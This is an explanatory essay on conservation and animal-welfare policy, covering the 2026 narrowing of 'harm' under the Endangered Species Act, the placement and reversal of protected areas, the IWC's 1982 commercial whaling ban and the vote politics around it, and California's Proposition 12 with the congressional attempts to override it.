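The 2026 change that could affect the most species concerns the meaning of "harm" in the ban on taking animals. Since 1975 the government had interpreted the word to include destroying habitat in ways that injure or kill animals, and the Supreme Court upheld this reading in 1995. In July 2026 the two wildlife services withdrew it. Their final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants* (2026), relies on a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of a statute and asked for the single best one. The services concluded that the best reading was the one in Justice Antonin Scalia's 1995 dissent, which would limit the ban to acts aimed at particular animals.

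Two months later Brian Nesvik, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service, told his staff this meant that "felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it" unless someone fells it in order to kill or capture them. The Interior Department replied to critics that hunting, trapping and other killing remain illegal. Dan Ashe, who ran the service under President Obama, called the directive "a huge loophole" in ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026). His complaint seems fair, since habitat loss threatens most listed species and developers rarely clear land in order to kill the animals on it.

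The new reading of "harm" binds government staff, but not judges. A private group can still bring a citizen suit against a timber company and argue for the old one. Deborah Sivas, an environmental lawyer, notes in Stanford Law School's *Endangered Species Act's 'harm' rule, explained* (2026) that the courts will now have the final say on what the word means. Holland & Hart's *Recent Protected Wildlife Developments* reports at least six legal challenges to the rule itself.

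Advocates have won some of these cases. In March 2026 a federal judge struck down several earlier changes to the consultation rules because they contradicted the Act, according to E&E News' *Judge nixes Trump changes to Endangered Species Act regs*. But the Trump administration issued two more rules in July. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* reports that one of them ends a general rule that extended protections to newly listed threatened species by default. The first Trump administration made similar changes, and the Biden administration reversed them. The statute has changed much less over that time than the rules that interpret it, because amending it takes a majority in both houses and a president willing to sign.

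### Has it worked?

Supporters of the Act point out that very few listed species have gone extinct. Bittel (2026), in *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not*, written for an environmental group, puts the number at 32 of about 1,700, some of which had probably gone extinct before the government listed them. Critics prefer to count recoveries. By 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service had delisted 54 species because they had recovered and moved another 56 from endangered to threatened. Republicans in Congress often cite a recovery rate of about 3 per cent.

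Neither figure is strong evidence of what the Act achieved. A species might have survived without the Act, or failed to recover because the government listed it too late. In 1993 David Wilcove and colleagues found that the typical animal had only about 1,000 individuals left when the government listed it, and the typical plant fewer than 120. Famous recoveries are also hard to credit to the Act. The bald eagle recovered under the Act, but the government had banned most uses of DDT, the pesticide that thinned its eggshells, the year before the Act passed.

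A better test is to compare outcomes with what would have happened without the Act. Noah Greenwald and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the Act had prevented about 291 extinctions. They assumed an extinction risk for unprotected species and compared the losses it implied with the actual losses, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and Greenwald works for a group that sues under the Act. In 2007, Paul Ferraro and colleagues matched listed species with similar unlisted ones. They found that listing helped when substantial government money came with it, but that listed species without such money did worse on average than their matches.

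One possible explanation is that the Act gives some landowners a reason to get rid of animals before anyone finds them. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied more than a thousand forest plots in North Carolina, where the red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. Owners whose plots were closer to known woodpecker colonies were more likely to cut their trees, and they cut them younger. The law had made old pines a liability, so these owners may have acted without having anything against woodpeckers. Since 1995 the government has tried to fix this with agreements that promise landowners no new restrictions if their land attracts more birds.

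### Who wanted parks

Setting land aside is the other main way to protect wild animals, and its supporters have always been a mixed group. The Northern Pacific Railroad lobbied for Yellowstone, the first national park, in 1872 because it hoped to carry the tourists. Theodore Roosevelt and other wealthy sportsmen founded the Boone and Crockett Club in 1887 and campaigned to protect the park's game. American hunters later backed a tax on guns and ammunition that pays for state wildlife programmes. In Britain, aristocratic big-game hunters, whom critics nicknamed the "penitent butchers", founded a society in 1903 to promote reserves in Africa.

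Hunters still matter to conservation. Peter Lindsey and colleagues estimated in 2007 that trophy hunting operations in sub-Saharan Africa covered at least 1.4 million square kilometres, more than the region's national parks. In Namibia, rural communities manage the wildlife on about a fifth of the country's land and earn money from tourists and hunters. American landowners can claim a tax deduction if they permanently give up the right to build on their land. People with different motives can all support the same reserve, although a hunting ban or a collapse in tourism can quickly end some of that support.

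The opponents of parks were often people with no political power who lost a lot when a park was created. The American government kept Native Americans out of Yellowstone, and the British colonial authorities moved the Maasai out of the Serengeti in 1959.

### How much land and sea

In December 2022 nearly every government in the world agreed to conserve 30 per cent of land and 30 per cent of the sea by 2030. The United States, which has never joined the biodiversity convention, was not a party to the deal. The UN's *Protected Planet Report 2024* found that protected and conserved areas covered 17.6 per cent of land and inland waters and 8.4 per cent of the ocean. To meet the land target, governments had six years to add an area about the size of Brazil and Australia combined, but the land share had risen by less than half a percentage point since 2020.

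Protection is growing faster at sea. French Polynesia announced a protected area of almost five million square kilometres in 2025, which helped bring the protected share of the ocean close to 10 per cent. A treaty that lets countries create reserves on the high seas took effect in January 2026. But many marine reserves permit industrial fishing, and the Marine Conservation Institute, which grades them, finds that only about 3 per cent of the ocean has full or high protection.

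### Land that few others want

A government that has promised to protect a percentage of its land can do so most cheaply by choosing mountains, deserts and ice. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff tested for this in *High and Far* (2009) by comparing protected land in each of 147 countries with a random sample of that country's unprotected land. In most countries, the protected land was higher, steeper, further from roads and cities, and less suitable for farming. The bias was stronger for the reserves with the strictest rules.

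This matters for measuring what reserves achieve. A forest on a remote mountain would survive better than the average forest even without a park. In a second study, published in 2011, Joppa and Pfaff therefore compared each protected plot with unprotected plots of similar slope, elevation and remoteness. Protection still reduced the loss of natural vegetation in 75 per cent of the countries, but in about 80 per cent of the countries this comparison cut the estimated effect by half or more. Kwaw Andam and colleagues had already found a similar result in Costa Rica, estimating that about 10 per cent of the protected forest would have disappeared without protection.

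The pattern continued after governments promised to do better. Oscar Venter and colleagues studied the reserves created between 2004 and 2014 and found that countries had avoided good farmland and had not favoured places rich in threatened animals. The expansion brought 85 threatened vertebrate species into the network for the first time. Governments could have covered more than 2,500 for the same cost if they had chosen sites to protect threatened species.

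The historian Alfred Runte argued in 1979 that American parks began on land with little economic value. Congress heard in 1872 that Yellowstone was too high and cold to farm and unlikely to contain valuable minerals, so reserving it would take nothing from anyone Congress cared about. Other historians think Runte overstated the argument, since some later parks did include valuable timber. Reserves on land with little economic value can become useful later, when roads and farms reach them, but they may not survive that long.

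### Reserves that governments take back

In *The Uncertain Future of Protected Lands and Waters* (2019), Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues counted 3,749 legal changes that weakened, shrank or abolished protected areas in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain, and loosened the rules on a further 1.66 million. More than three-quarters of the changes dated from 2000 or later, although older ones are harder to find in the archives. About 62 per cent of all the changes involved industrial-scale development such as mining, oil drilling and large infrastructure.

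Reserves that depend on one official's decision are especially vulnerable to reversal. American presidents can create national monuments on federal land without Congress's approval. Barack Obama created Bears Ears, in Utah, in 2016 at the request of five Native American tribes. Donald Trump cut it by about 85 per cent a year later, and Joe Biden restored it in 2021. In 2025 the Justice Department concluded that a president may abolish a monument altogether, and withdrew a contrary opinion from 1938.

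## The international ban on commercial whaling

Whales cross oceans, so one country can't protect them with a national park as it can animals that stay within its borders. For most of the twentieth century, any country could send ships to hunt whales on the high seas. Protecting them took an agreement among governments, and nobody could force a government to join or to stay.

In 1946 the main whaling countries signed a treaty that created the International Whaling Commission (IWC). Its job was to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. Members met regularly to set catch limits, which for decades were far too high. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimates that whalers killed about 700,000 whales in the 1960s alone.

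Two rules made a complete ban seem unachievable. A new catch limit needed three-quarters of the votes cast for or against, so a fairly small group of whaling countries could block it. Any member that lost a vote could also exempt itself by filing an objection within 90 days.

### Changing who voted

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. Supporters proposed this at the IWC every year from 1972 to 1974 but failed each time, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. In 1974 they won a compromise that set separate limits for each whale population and soon ended legal hunting of several depleted ones. Meanwhile, Greenpeace activists began steering small boats between whales and Soviet harpoons, and film of the encounters made opposition to whaling a popular cause.

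But public opinion in Canada or the United States did not change the balance of votes in the IWC. It had about 20 members in the 1970s, of which eight to ten usually followed Japan. The treaty let any country join if it paid its dues, even one without a whaling fleet or a coast.

The most important recruit was Seychelles, which had become independent in 1976. Sidney Holt, a marine biologist who worked with its delegation, recalls in *Negotiating the Indian Ocean Whale Sanctuary* that local conservationists already had considerable influence there. In 1979 Seychelles proposed closing the whole Indian Ocean to whaling, down to the Antarctic ice. When it became clear that this would fall short of a three-quarters majority, its delegates moved the southern boundary north to let Japan and the Soviet Union keep their main hunting grounds for minke whales, a small and still numerous species, and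 the smaller sanctuary passed.

In 1980 Seychelles proposed a ban on killing sperm whales. NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* reported that the proposal failed, although 14 countries voted for it and only six against. Canada was the only non-whaling country to vote no, and the ban would have passed if it had voted yes. Protesters burned a replica of the Canadian flag outside the hotel.

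Between 1980 and 1982 another 18 countries joined, most of them sympathetic to a ban. Forbes magazine reported in 1991 that campaigners linked to Greenpeace had paid some small states' dues and supplied some of their delegates. During the 1982 meeting, a consultant to Japan's whaling association sent a cable questioning the credentials of St Lucia's delegation and apparently alleging that two of its members were Libyan terrorists. The meeting stopped until St Lucia's prime minister confirmed that the delegates were his.

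### The bargain at Brighton

*Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (House Committee on Foreign Affairs, 1982) includes a congressional staff member's account of the meeting. Five countries came to Brighton with proposals to end or suspend whaling. Their governments agreed beforehand to unite behind the one with the best chance of passing, a Seychelles plan that gave whalers three years to wind down.

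The plan set the catch limit for every commercially hunted whale population at zero. People generally call this a moratorium now, although the plan did not declare one. The zero limit mattered because whaling countries would later need three-quarters of the votes to raise it.

Some countries that wanted to protect whales hesitated to back the ban. The Netherlands, for example, feared that the whaling countries would walk out and hunt with no rules. The ban's supporters therefore bargained with the next year's catch limits. In committee, where a simple majority was enough, they voted for very low limits, including 2,467 minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere. Once the ban had passed, they abstained or stayed silent while the whaling countries raised that figure to 7,072. Altogether, the deal allowed whalers to kill about 6,000 more whales in 1983 than the committee had recommended.

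The ban passed on 23 July 1982 by 25 votes to seven, with five abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. The ban would have failed if two of its supporters had voted no.

The 25 countries that voted for the ban had various reasons. Antigua's delegate said that the humane question mattered more than the numbers. Several Latin American governments were more concerned about control of their own coastal waters, and voted yes after putting their claims on record. Spain still had whalers but had already decided to phase them out.

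Norway and Japan objected that the treaty required decisions to rest on scientific findings, and that the IWC's scientists had not recommended a total ban. Their case was strong for minke whales, which even the Seychelles delegate said were in no danger of extinction in the Southern Hemisphere, but much weaker for other populations. Most of the scientists thought that Peru had overestimated its Bryde's whales by two to six times and that only about 1,000 were left. The dispute continued after the science improved. By 1993, many members opposed whaling whether or not it was sustainable, and the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned that year because the IWC would not adopt his committee's method for setting safe catches.

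### Why most governments could afford it

Hardly any of the 25 governments that voted for the ban still had a commercial whaling industry. Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and Australia had all been whaling nations, but their companies had stopped because whaling made little money. Fleets had to search longer for fewer whales. Makers of soap and margarine had switched from whale oil to vegetable oils, and manufacturers had replaced sperm oil with other lubricants. A British or Australian minister could therefore please many voters by supporting the ban, without putting anyone out of work.

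The United States did have whalers to protect. Indigenous hunters in Alaska took bowhead whales for food, and American delegates made sure that the same meeting adopted separate rules for subsistence hunting. Japan's commissioner pointed out that there were fewer than 4,000 bowheads and hundreds of thousands of minkes. His complaint of a double standard was reasonable if the ban was meant to prevent extinctions, but not if it was meant to end the whaling industry.

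### Enforcement by one powerful member

The United States could punish countries that undermined the IWC, which had no power to do so itself. The 1971 Pelly Amendment lets the Secretary of Commerce certify that a country is undermining the IWC, and the president may then ban imports of that country's fish. The 1979 Packwood-Magnuson Amendment added an automatic penalty that cut the amount of fish a certified country could catch in American waters by at least half.

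The threat often worked. *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (Caron, 1995) describes how Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to respect their minke limits after the United States certified them in 1974. Four years later, the United States threatened Chile, Peru and South Korea, which hunted outside the IWC, and all three joined. But membership also gave them votes, and Peru and South Korea voted against the ban in 1982.

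Japan filed an objection to the ban, then agreed to withdraw it if the United States did not certify Japan. American conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required the government to certify Japan. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1986, according to ELR's *Japan Whaling Ass'n v. American Cetacean Soc'y* (1986). Under the agreement, Japan withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988.

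In 1988 President Reagan cut Japan's fishing allocation by 100 per cent because it was still killing whales, this time under research permits. He called this the strongest sanction possible under the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment (Reagan Library, 1988). But the United States had been reserving more and more of its fish for its own fleet, and the Japanese scholar Sumi called the penalty "purely symbolic" because Japan had no allocation left to lose. Reagan could also have banned Japanese fish imports but chose not to. *Norwegian Whaling and the Pelly Amendment* (Hawes, 2015) describes how the United States threatened an embargo when Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, but President Clinton never imposed one. Trade with Japan and Norway was worth much more to the United States than a few hundred minke whales, and no president has ever used the import ban over whaling.

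### Legal ways to keep hunting

Norway never withdrew its objection, so the ban does not bind it. Russia's objection also stands, although the Soviet fleet stopped commercial whaling in 1987.

Iceland had not objected to the ban in time. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a *reservation*, a statement that it did not accept the ban. Members let it back in by a single vote, according to Scoop's *Iceland's membership of International Whaling Commission*. Greenpeace asked what would stop other countries from leaving and returning on their own terms.

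Japan relied on an article of the treaty that lets a government issue permits to kill whales for research. It killed thousands this way, mostly in the Antarctic, and sold the meat. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that Japan's main Antarctic programme did not qualify as scientific research under the treaty. Japan cancelled the programme and started another with a lower quota the following year.

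In 2018 Japan asked the IWC to let commercial whaling resume and lost the vote 41 to 27. It left the treaty in mid-2019 and began commercial hunts off its own coast the next day. Japan's departure was a defeat for the IWC, but it also ended Japan's Antarctic hunt, because only treaty members can use the research exemption.

The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) estimates that Japan, Norway and Iceland together killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024. These exemptions weakened the ban, but they probably also made it possible. Several governments voted for the ban only because they believed that the whaling countries would stay in the IWC, and those countries might have left at once if the treaty had allowed no exemptions.

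### Japan recruits its own members

Campaigners had shown that a country with no interest in whaling could join the IWC and vote, and from the 1990s Japan recruited such countries too. The Independent's *Japan buys votes to take control of whaling body* describes a ten-year campaign in which Japan used foreign aid to bring in small countries, some of them landlocked. In remarks that Scoop reprinted, Antigua's prime minister, Lester Bird, said he saw no reason not to support Japan in return for assistance, as long as the whales were not endangered. Masayuki Komatsu, a senior Japanese fisheries official, acknowledged in 2001 that Japan used promises of aid to win support.

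Both sides courted members, and MercoPress (2006) reported that each pressed friendly countries to pay their dues and attend and vote. Japan could spend far more than its opponents. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a majority for the first time, when a declaration condemning the ban passed by 33 votes to 32.

The ban survived because repealing it takes three-quarters of the votes, just as adopting it did. The same requirement had obstructed campaigners for ten years before the ban, and it still prevents them from winning much more. A proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed at the IWC's meeting in Hobart, Australia, in autumn 2026, as it had at several earlier meetings.

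At the same meeting, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that would have opened a path back to commercial hunting. St Lucia was one of four co-sponsors. Both countries had voted for the ban in 1982, when St Lucia's delegate compared killing sperm whales to "casting Rodin statues into dinner plates". Antigua has never had a whaling industry, but its commissioner has put Japanese aid at more than $200 million over two decades, according to OceanCare's *Antigua and Barbuda submits whaling resolution*. A state with no stake in an issue can easily change sides. The resolution was withdrawn on the last day without a vote, so the ban stayed in place (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

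### Norway, Japan and Iceland in 2026

Whalers around the world killed 6,718 whales in 1986 and 1,213 in 2023, according to IWC figures published by Statista. The 2023 total includes subsistence hunts, which the ban does not cover.

Norway and Japan still hunt whales commercially, though neither has much of a market. Norwegian whalers caught about half of their 1,000-minke quota in 2023. Japan took 294 whales that year and has since added fin whales, the second-largest species, to its hunt.

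Iceland may soon end commercial whaling. It resumed whaling in June 2026 after two summers without a hunt, and by September its whalers had killed 80 fin whales out of a quota of 150, according to *Iceland towards ban on whaling* (Williams, 2026). One company catches them, mainly to sell the meat in Japan. AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026) reported that the government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could end the hunt and leave Norway and Japan as the only commercial whaling countries.

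### How much of the recovery is due to the ban

Humpbacks have recovered best. Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the population off Brazil had grown from about 450 in the 1950s to almost 25,000, close to its size before whaling. The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026) reported that some 50,000 off Australia were heading for the Antarctic in September 2026. Fin whales are recovering more slowly. Antarctic blue whales have increased from a few hundred in the early 1970s to a few thousand, but there were once more than 200,000.

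Blue and humpback whales were already increasing before the international ban on commercial whaling took effect in 1986. Their recovery owes more to the IWC's 1966 ban on hunting them, and to the international observers who from 1972 made it harder for Soviet ships to keep killing protected whales in secret. Clare Perry of the Environmental Investigation Agency told Mongabay (2026) that the 1986 ban "literally saved the great whales from extinction", but this timing does not support her claim for every species.

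Most of the fall in catches also came before the ban. Whalers killed about 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s, while the catch limit in 1982 was about 14,000. Scarcity had made whales expensive to catch, and people had less use for whale products.

But market forces might not have saved the remaining whales. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a whaling company could make more money by killing every whale and investing the proceeds than by waiting for such slow-breeding animals to multiply. Ships hunting common species could also have kept killing any rare whales they met.

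The 1982 ban most helped the whales that people were still hunting legally, such as minkes, Bryde's whales and the fin whales off Spain. If whalers had kept killing the roughly 12,000 a year that the IWC allowed for 1983, they would have killed more than 450,000 by 2024, about ten times as many as Japan, Norway and Iceland did. Falling demand would have reduced that number, perhaps by a lot. The ban also kept fleets from returning to humpbacks once there were enough to be worth hunting.

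The ban on commercial whaling does not address the main causes of death for the North Atlantic right whale, which are now collisions with ships and entanglement in fishing gear. Governments agreed to protect the species in the 1930s, but fewer than 400 remain.

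## California's Proposition 12 and the attempts to overturn it

California eats about 13 per cent of the country's pork but raises almost none of it, much as most of the governments that banned commercial whaling had no whalers left. In November 2018 its voters approved Proposition 12, which sets minimum living conditions for hens, breeding pigs and veal calves, and bars shops from selling eggs or meat from animals kept in worse conditions. Pig farmers in Iowa and North Carolina, who could not vote on the measure, would have to change their barns to keep selling to California.

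### What the law requires

Proposition 12 requires egg-laying hens to live cage-free, in a barn or outdoors, with perches, nest boxes and somewhere to scratch and dust-bathe. Each hen must have at least 1 to 1.5 square feet of floor space, depending on the barn's design. A hen in a standard American cage had about 67 square inches, less than a sheet of writing paper. A breeding sow must have 24 square feet and be able to turn around, which she can't do in the usual crate of about 14 square feet. A veal calf must have 43 square feet.

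The law has large gaps. Farmers may still keep a sow in a crate for five days before she gives birth and while she nurses. The sales ban covers bacon, chops and other whole cuts, but not sausages or the ham in a ready-made sandwich. The law requires more room for breeding sows, but not for the pigs raised for meat. It also excludes chickens raised for meat, which far outnumber all the animals it covers.

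California cannot tell an Iowa farmer how to keep pigs, so Proposition 12 restricts what can be sold in the state. Anyone who knowingly sells pork or eggs that break its rules risks a fine of up to $1,000 and up to 180 days in jail. An earlier ballot measure, Proposition 2 of 2008, applied only to farms inside California. Egg companies elsewhere could have kept their cages and undercut the Californian farms that gave theirs up, so in 2010 the state legislature extended the rule to imported eggs. Massachusetts voters approved a similar sales ban in 2016 as part of Question 3, which passed with about 78 per cent of the vote.

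### Who campaigned

The Humane Society of the United States led the campaign for Proposition 12, and supporters raised around $13 million. Opponents raised less than $1 million. They included an association of Californian egg farmers and the National Pork Producers Council, the pork industry's main lobby group.

Some animal advocates, including the Humane Farming Association and PETA, also opposed the measure, at least as angrily as the farmers did. The Humane Farming Association pointed out that campaigners had promised in 2008 to get hens out of cages by 2015, and that Proposition 12 would allow cages with one square foot per hen until 2022. The promise had been broken because Proposition 2, the 2008 measure, said only that a hen must be able to turn around and spread her wings, and some farms responded by buying bigger cages. Supporters learned from this and put exact dimensions in Proposition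 12.

It won 63 per cent of the vote, or more than 7.5 million votes, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*. (The Humane Society took that name in 2025.)

### Why people vote for eggs they don't buy

Few of the Californians who voted for Proposition 12 had been buying cage-free eggs. These made up only 14 per cent of the eggs that Californians ate, according to shop scanner data in Vukina, Oh and Moschini's *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (2025). The *vote-buy gap* is the difference between the share of people who vote for a welfare standard and the share who pay for it when shopping, and here it was nearly 50 percentage points. It was slightly larger in 2008, when 63.5 per cent voted for Proposition 2 and cage-free and organic eggs had less than a tenth of the market (Malone 2016).

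Farmers tend to regard this as hypocrisy at their expense. But the two figures describe different groups, since some voters, such as vegans, don't buy eggs, and many egg buyers don't vote. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the same person would do both, using real snacks and real money.

Each participant first chose to buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack with no animal products, or nothing. The researchers then put people into groups of roughly five or fifty, and each group voted on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for all its members. If the ban passed, everyone chose again from the remaining options. About 80 per cent of those who had bought the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it.

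The researchers also tested several explanations:

- **Confusion.** Shoppers may wrongly believe that they already buy cage-free eggs. Clear labels did narrow the gap, but support for the ban still ran 15 to 20 points ahead of cage-free purchases, as one of the researchers, Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, reports.
- **Public good.** One shopper's choice affects very few hens, while a ban affects all of them. If that is the reason, the gap should be wider in large groups, where a ban changes more purchases.
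- **Expressive voting.** A single vote rarely decides anything, so people can enjoy voting for kindness without expecting to pay for it. This also predicts a wider gap in large groups.

The gap was wider in the small groups, which counts against the last two explanations. That left the researchers with the rather unsatisfying idea that people simply have different preferences as citizens and as shoppers.

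Vukina and his co-authors think that the public-good explanation is right after all, and their model makes it precise. Suppose a dozen caged eggs costs *p₁* and a dozen cage-free eggs costs *p₂*. Let λ be the amount a person would pay to spare the hens behind one dozen eggs, whoever eats them. When she shops, she controls only her own dozen, so she buys cage-free eggs if

λ > *p₂* − *p₁*

A ban would also change what *N* other people buy, so she votes for it if

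λ > (*p₂* − *p₁*) / (1 + *N*)

Suppose cage-free eggs cost a dollar more per dozen, and a shopper and 999 other people all buy caged eggs. She needs to value the hens behind each dozen at a dollar to change her shopping, but at only a tenth of a cent to vote for a ban, because the ban would change what all 1,000 people buy. Her preferences are the same when she shops and when she votes. Only someone who cares little or nothing about hens would vote no.

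The model also suggests that the cookie experiment was a weak test. The predicted gap is proportional to *N*/(1 + *N*), which rises quickly and then levels off. This factor is 0.80 with four caged-egg buyers in a group of five, and 0.98 with forty in a group of fifty. The gap should therefore have been only about a fifth wider in the large groups, and a modest experiment could easily miss that difference. Still, the gap was narrower in the large groups, which counts somewhat against the theory. When Vukina and colleagues matched Californian votes with egg purchases, the gap did depend on the price difference and on how unevenly people cared about animals.

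An experiment on poverty helps distinguish between the two explanations. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute describes a study in which participants could give money to poorer participants or vote for everyone in the group to do so. They were much more willing to vote for redistribution than to give alone when their gift would go to a random person or be split among all the poor. But they were as willing to give as to vote when the gift would go to a partner matched with them. The size of the group made no difference to how they voted, which is hard to reconcile with expressive voting. Participants seem to have been reluctant to give something up when the problem would remain about as large as before.

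Not everyone behaves this way. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk gave more than 3,500 people hypothetical choices about causes such as animal welfare and hunger, and most chose a mixture of donations and government action. Lusk reports in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* that close to 20 per cent would vote for a law but not donate. Respondents were not spending real money, so the true share may well be higher.

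### An illustrative example

Imagine a town of 1,000 people who all eat the same number of eggs. Thirty of them buy cage-free eggs without any prompting. Another 600 would accept a small extra cost if everyone bore it, but won't pay it alone. The other 370 refuse to pay at all. (These numbers are invented, although the split between yes and no matches the Californian vote.)

A binding vote in the town would pass the ban by 630 to 370 and protect all the hens, whereas leaving the choice to shoppers would protect about 3 per cent of them.

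Suppose the better eggs cost each person $20 more a year. If one of the 600 switches on her own, she spends $20 to protect a thousandth of the hens. If she votes for the ban and it passes, she spends the same $20 and the town protects every hen. She could reasonably vote for the ban even if she wouldn't buy the better eggs on her own.

The 30 committed shoppers are the caring minority in this town, and they cast fewer than 5 per cent of the yes votes. They can get the question onto the ballot, but to pass the ban they have to persuade at least 471 of the 600. They also have to keep the price down, because if a higher price scared off 130 of the 600, the vote would be tied and the ban would fail. The 370 who vote no have to pay too, so they have a lasting reason to look for a way out.

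### What it cost

In the cookie experiment, between 22 and 43 per cent of people who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing after it. Egg farmers worry that their customers will do the same. Lusk calls the result of such votes an "unfunded mandate", because voters require producers to spend money that shoppers have declined to provide.

Malone estimates that Californians paid between $0.48 and $1.08 more for a dozen eggs after the rules that followed Proposition 2 took effect in 2015. At about 300 eggs a year, that comes to between $12 and $27 a person. The effect on pork was larger. Economists at the US Department of Agriculture found in 2024 that the cuts Proposition 12 covered had become about 20 per cent more expensive in California, and loin about 40 per cent. Most households can absorb these increases, although they matter more to poor ones. Nobody knows how Californians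 would have voted in 2018 if the ballot paper had included these figures.

### National Pork Producers Council v. Ross

The pork producers had spent little on the election, but they took their case against the law to the Supreme Court. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that a state may not favour its own businesses over out-of-state ones. The producers admitted that Proposition 12 doesn't do that, since a Californian pig farmer has to follow the same rules as one in Iowa. They argued instead that a state may not in effect control farming elsewhere. They said that a packing plant cuts up each pig and sends the parts to many buyers, so a farmer could not easily raise some pigs for California and the rest for everyone else.

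In May 2023 all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid, or nearly always invalid, merely because it affects business in other states, as many ordinary state laws do. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Constitution addresses many weighty issues, but not "the type of pork chops California merchants may sell".

The producers' other argument came much closer to winning. Under an older test, a court may strike down even an impartial law if its burden on trade between states far outweighs its local benefits. The producers lost this argument by five votes to four. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly described a substantial burden, and six thought judges could weigh such a burden against the law's benefits. Only four held both views, one short of the majority the producers needed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote against them. She agreed with them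 about the burden but thought that no judge could weigh money against a moral objection to cruelty.

The ruling protected less than campaigners sometimes suggest. The producers lost before any trial, so no court had tested either side's claims about costs or pig welfare. Justice Brett Kavanaugh listed other parts of the Constitution that future opponents might try. He also worried that a state might next ban the sale of fruit picked by undocumented immigrants, a fair challenge to anyone who supports such bans only when they help pigs. The Court also said that Congress could override laws like Proposition 12.

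### The Save Our Bacon provision

Congress had already considered doing so several times. Steve King, an Iowa Republican, got a measure of this kind into the House versions of the 2014 and 2018 farm bills, and negotiators removed it both times. (A farm bill is the very large law, usually renewed every five years or so, that sets farm subsidies and food aid.)

In 2025 another Iowa Republican, Ashley Hinson, introduced the Save Our Bacon Act. It would let a state regulate its own livestock farms but not set conditions for meat from animals raised elsewhere. California has so few pigs that its pork rule would then have applied to almost no pork. Glenn Thompson, who chairs the House Agriculture Committee, later put nearly identical wording into Section 12006 of the 2026 farm bill, according to the campaign page *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*. An unpopular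 clause is more likely to pass in a farm bill because many members can't risk voting against the rest of it.

The House passed the farm bill on 30 April 2026 by 224 votes to 200. In June, the Senate Agriculture Committee's chairman published a draft without the provision (Bridges, 2026, *Senate Ag Committee Farm Bill Spares Animal Welfare Law, for Now*). His committee approved its version on 16 September, with the parties split. House leaders kept pressing for the provision in the negotiations that followed, according to Rise for Animals' *VICTORY* (2026).

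On 6 December the leaders of both committees released an agreed text without the provision. Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) counts this as the fifth failure in Congress since 2008 and credits a broad coalition of more than 7,200 organisations and individuals. The coalition probably helped, but the Senate's rules may have mattered as much. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass it without Democrats, who had also just won control of both chambers from January. Campaigners only had to block a change, like the opponents of whaling, who needed only a quarter of the votes to keep their ban.

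The pork producers did get a provision in the agreed bill that would require the Department of Agriculture to study how the California and Massachusetts laws affect farmers, shoppers, food prices and trade between states. Both chairmen see these reports as a basis for future action in Congress, according to Hoffmann's *Ag chairmen address omission of Save Our Bacon* (2026). The National Pork Producers Council has promised to keep trying. Its president, Rob Brenneman, said the group had told negotiators that it was "open to options", according to Southeast AgNET's *National Pork Producers Council Expresses Disappointment* (2026).

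As of 8 December 2026, the farm bill had not become law. Its supporters hoped to attach it to a spending measure that Congress had to pass by 11 December to keep the government open, but House leaders were considering a shorter measure without it. *Farm bill complicates efforts to avert government shutdown* (Cameron, 2026) quotes one analyst who called the farm bill's chances "a toss-up at best". The disputes were about food aid, pesticides and foreign ownership of farmland, and hardly about pigs. Proposition 12 stays in force whether or not this version passes, although a later Congress could take up the provision again.

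### Farmers who wanted to keep the law

Some of the people who fought the Save Our Bacon provision hardest are pig farmers. Joe Maxwell, a fourth-generation hog farmer and former lieutenant governor of Missouri, co-founded Farm Action, a group that opposes the provision. He gets about 5 per cent more for the hogs he sells in California than for those he sells elsewhere. Moynihan (2026) takes its title from his warning: *'If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market'*.

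A farmer who has paid for bigger pens can't get that money back. While Proposition 12 stands, he can charge more for his pork because farmers who use crates can't sell to the same market. If Congress overrides the law, those farmers can undercut him while he is still paying off his barn. He now has a good reason to defend the law, even if he has always voted against animal welfare laws and still thinks this one is foolish.

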